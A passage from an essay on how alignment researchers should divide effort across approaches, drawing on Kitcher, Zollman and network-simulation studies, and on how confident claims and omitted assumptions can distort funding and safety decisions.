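| 7 | 3 | 84% |
| 6 | 4 | 85% |
| 5 | 5 | 83% |

Moving three people from X to Y raises the field's chance by 16 percentage points, because the tenth person on X adds very little. The calculation doesn't depend on what those three people believe. They can agree with everyone else that Y is probably wrong, and the field still has an 84% chance.

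They do need a reason to go, and Kitcher pointed out that ambition can supply one. If the researchers on the successful approach share the credit equally, each of ten people on X can expect 6.8% of it. One who moves to Y alone can expect 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. A second person also gains slightly by moving, but a third doesn't, so ambitious researchers would settle with eight on X and two on Y. The field would then have an 81% chance of success, compared with 68% if everyone worked on the likelier approach. People who care only about the field's success can do better still by asking where one more person would help most.

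This is a simplification, since real researchers don't know the probabilities, and X and Y might both be wrong. Some people are also much better suited to one approach. But people on the same approach often make the same mistakes, so their chances of success aren't independent, and this usually makes spreading people across approaches more valuable than the table shows.

### Simulated research communities

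In Kitcher's picture, the odds are fixed. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) uses computer simulations to study researchers who learn as they go. They choose between two methods whose success rates they don't know. In each round, each researcher tries the method she thinks is better, sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and revises her estimates.

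Communities in which everyone could see everyone else's results agreed sooner than communities with fewer connections, but were more likely to settle on the worse method. Zollman compared this to research on stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of biopsies from more than a thousand patients found no sign of bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

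For example, suppose an established method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, although nobody knows this. Three teams each try the new method ten times, and each will abandon it if it works in fewer than half the trials that team knows about. If they pool their thirty trials, there is about a 10% chance that bad luck makes all three abandon it. If each team sees only its own ten, each has a 17% chance of abandoning it, but the chance that all three do is 0.17³, or about 0.5%. At least one team will almost certainly keep using the new method, and the others can learn from that team later.

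Strong opinions had a similar effect in Zollman's simulations. Scientists who began with more extreme views took longer to give up a method after bad results, so the community kept testing both methods. But when he combined extreme opinions with few connections, the community did badly because its members kept disagreeing for too long.

Later work has made these results look less general. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the settings of a similar model in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that restricting communication helps only in a fairly small range of cases, where the problem is hard because there are few researchers, little data or little difference between the methods. In many other cases, sharing everything did no harm and got the community to the answer sooner.

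Alignment differs from the hard cases in the simulations, though it might seem to be one of them. The simulated scientists receive a fair, if noisy, sample of how well each method works in every round. An alignment researcher testing a method on today's systems gets no such sample of how it will work on much more capable ones. There may be no later results to end her disagreement with colleagues, so we can't infer from the simulations how long it should last.

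Nathan Gabriel and O'Connor's *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024) offers the closest support for defending overconfidence. Its simulated scientists tended to ignore results that didn't fit their current beliefs. A moderate bias often improved what the group learned, though a stronger one could make it worse. This result favours the view that individual irrationality can help a field.

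But it doesn't show that the field needs it. The scientists in these models work on whichever method they currently believe is better, so both methods stay in use only if people believe different things. But real researchers can work on a method they think is worse. If three people agree to keep testing Y for two years whatever the first results show, they provide the diversity without ignoring any evidence.

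### Endorsing an unlikely theory

Will Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* (2018) describes an attitude that suits those three people. Someone who endorses a theory commits to developing and defending it in her research, but doesn't have to believe it. She can endorse it partly for reasons unrelated to whether it is true, for example because it is promising and hardly anyone else is working on it. Endorsement is like acceptance, except that she also argues for the theory among other researchers.

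The MIRI researcher's advice to act in ways an observer couldn't distinguish from confidence fits endorsement quite well. A person can argue for Y at a conference, look for the best reply to every objection and stick with it after one bad result, while thinking it has a 30% chance of being right. If her colleagues do the same for X, they may find flaws in both that they would have missed if everyone had just agreed that X was 70% likely and Y 30%.

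Like the leader who tells her team that the method will work, she avoids misleading people only if her audience knows what she is doing. Everyone in court knows the lawyers' role, but scientific conferences don't have such a clear convention.

### When private confidence becomes public

Generating ideas may benefit from some one-sidedness, but funding committees and safety reviews exist to choose between ideas, and they need honest probabilities.

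In the example with two approaches, a funder who knows that X has a 70% chance of being right should support six people on X and four on Y. If the supporters of X persuade her that the chance is 95%, nine and one will look like the best split. That split cuts the field's real chance of success from 85% to 76%, even if everyone she funds works just as hard. Over time she may also learn to discount what applicants tell her. She would then take an applicant's honest 30% to mean 15%, which gives the next applicant a reason to exaggerate.

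Colleagues can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and one researcher has a result that doubles them to 2:1, a probability of 67%. Two others with no results of their own adopt her view and state it just as confidently. A newcomer who thinks all three reached it independently will double the odds three times, to 8:1, or 89%. The average of researchers' opinions is only useful if some of them formed their own. It would help if researchers said what they had thought before hearing from anyone else, as well as what they think now.

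Overconfident announcements are especially hard to assess in a field with weak feedback. One person who follows alignment research has described talking to a long-time researcher who believed they had made a major breakthrough and would be able to solve the problem. The listener didn't simply accept the claim, because researchers can trick themselves into thinking they have a breakthrough. If researchers regularly overstate their results, people will be just as sceptical of a real breakthrough.

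Safety claims can go wrong even when nobody exaggerates. A team may accept two assumptions for the length of a project, giving the first an 80% chance of being true and the second 80% if the first is. After two years it concludes that, under these assumptions, a system has a 95% chance of being safe to release. The team's real estimate, if it counts on the system being safe only when both assumptions hold, is

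0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.61.

If the summary leaves out the assumptions, the company's executives read that the system is 95% likely to be safe. The researchers might all have said 61% if asked, but an executive who sees only the summary has no reason to ask them.
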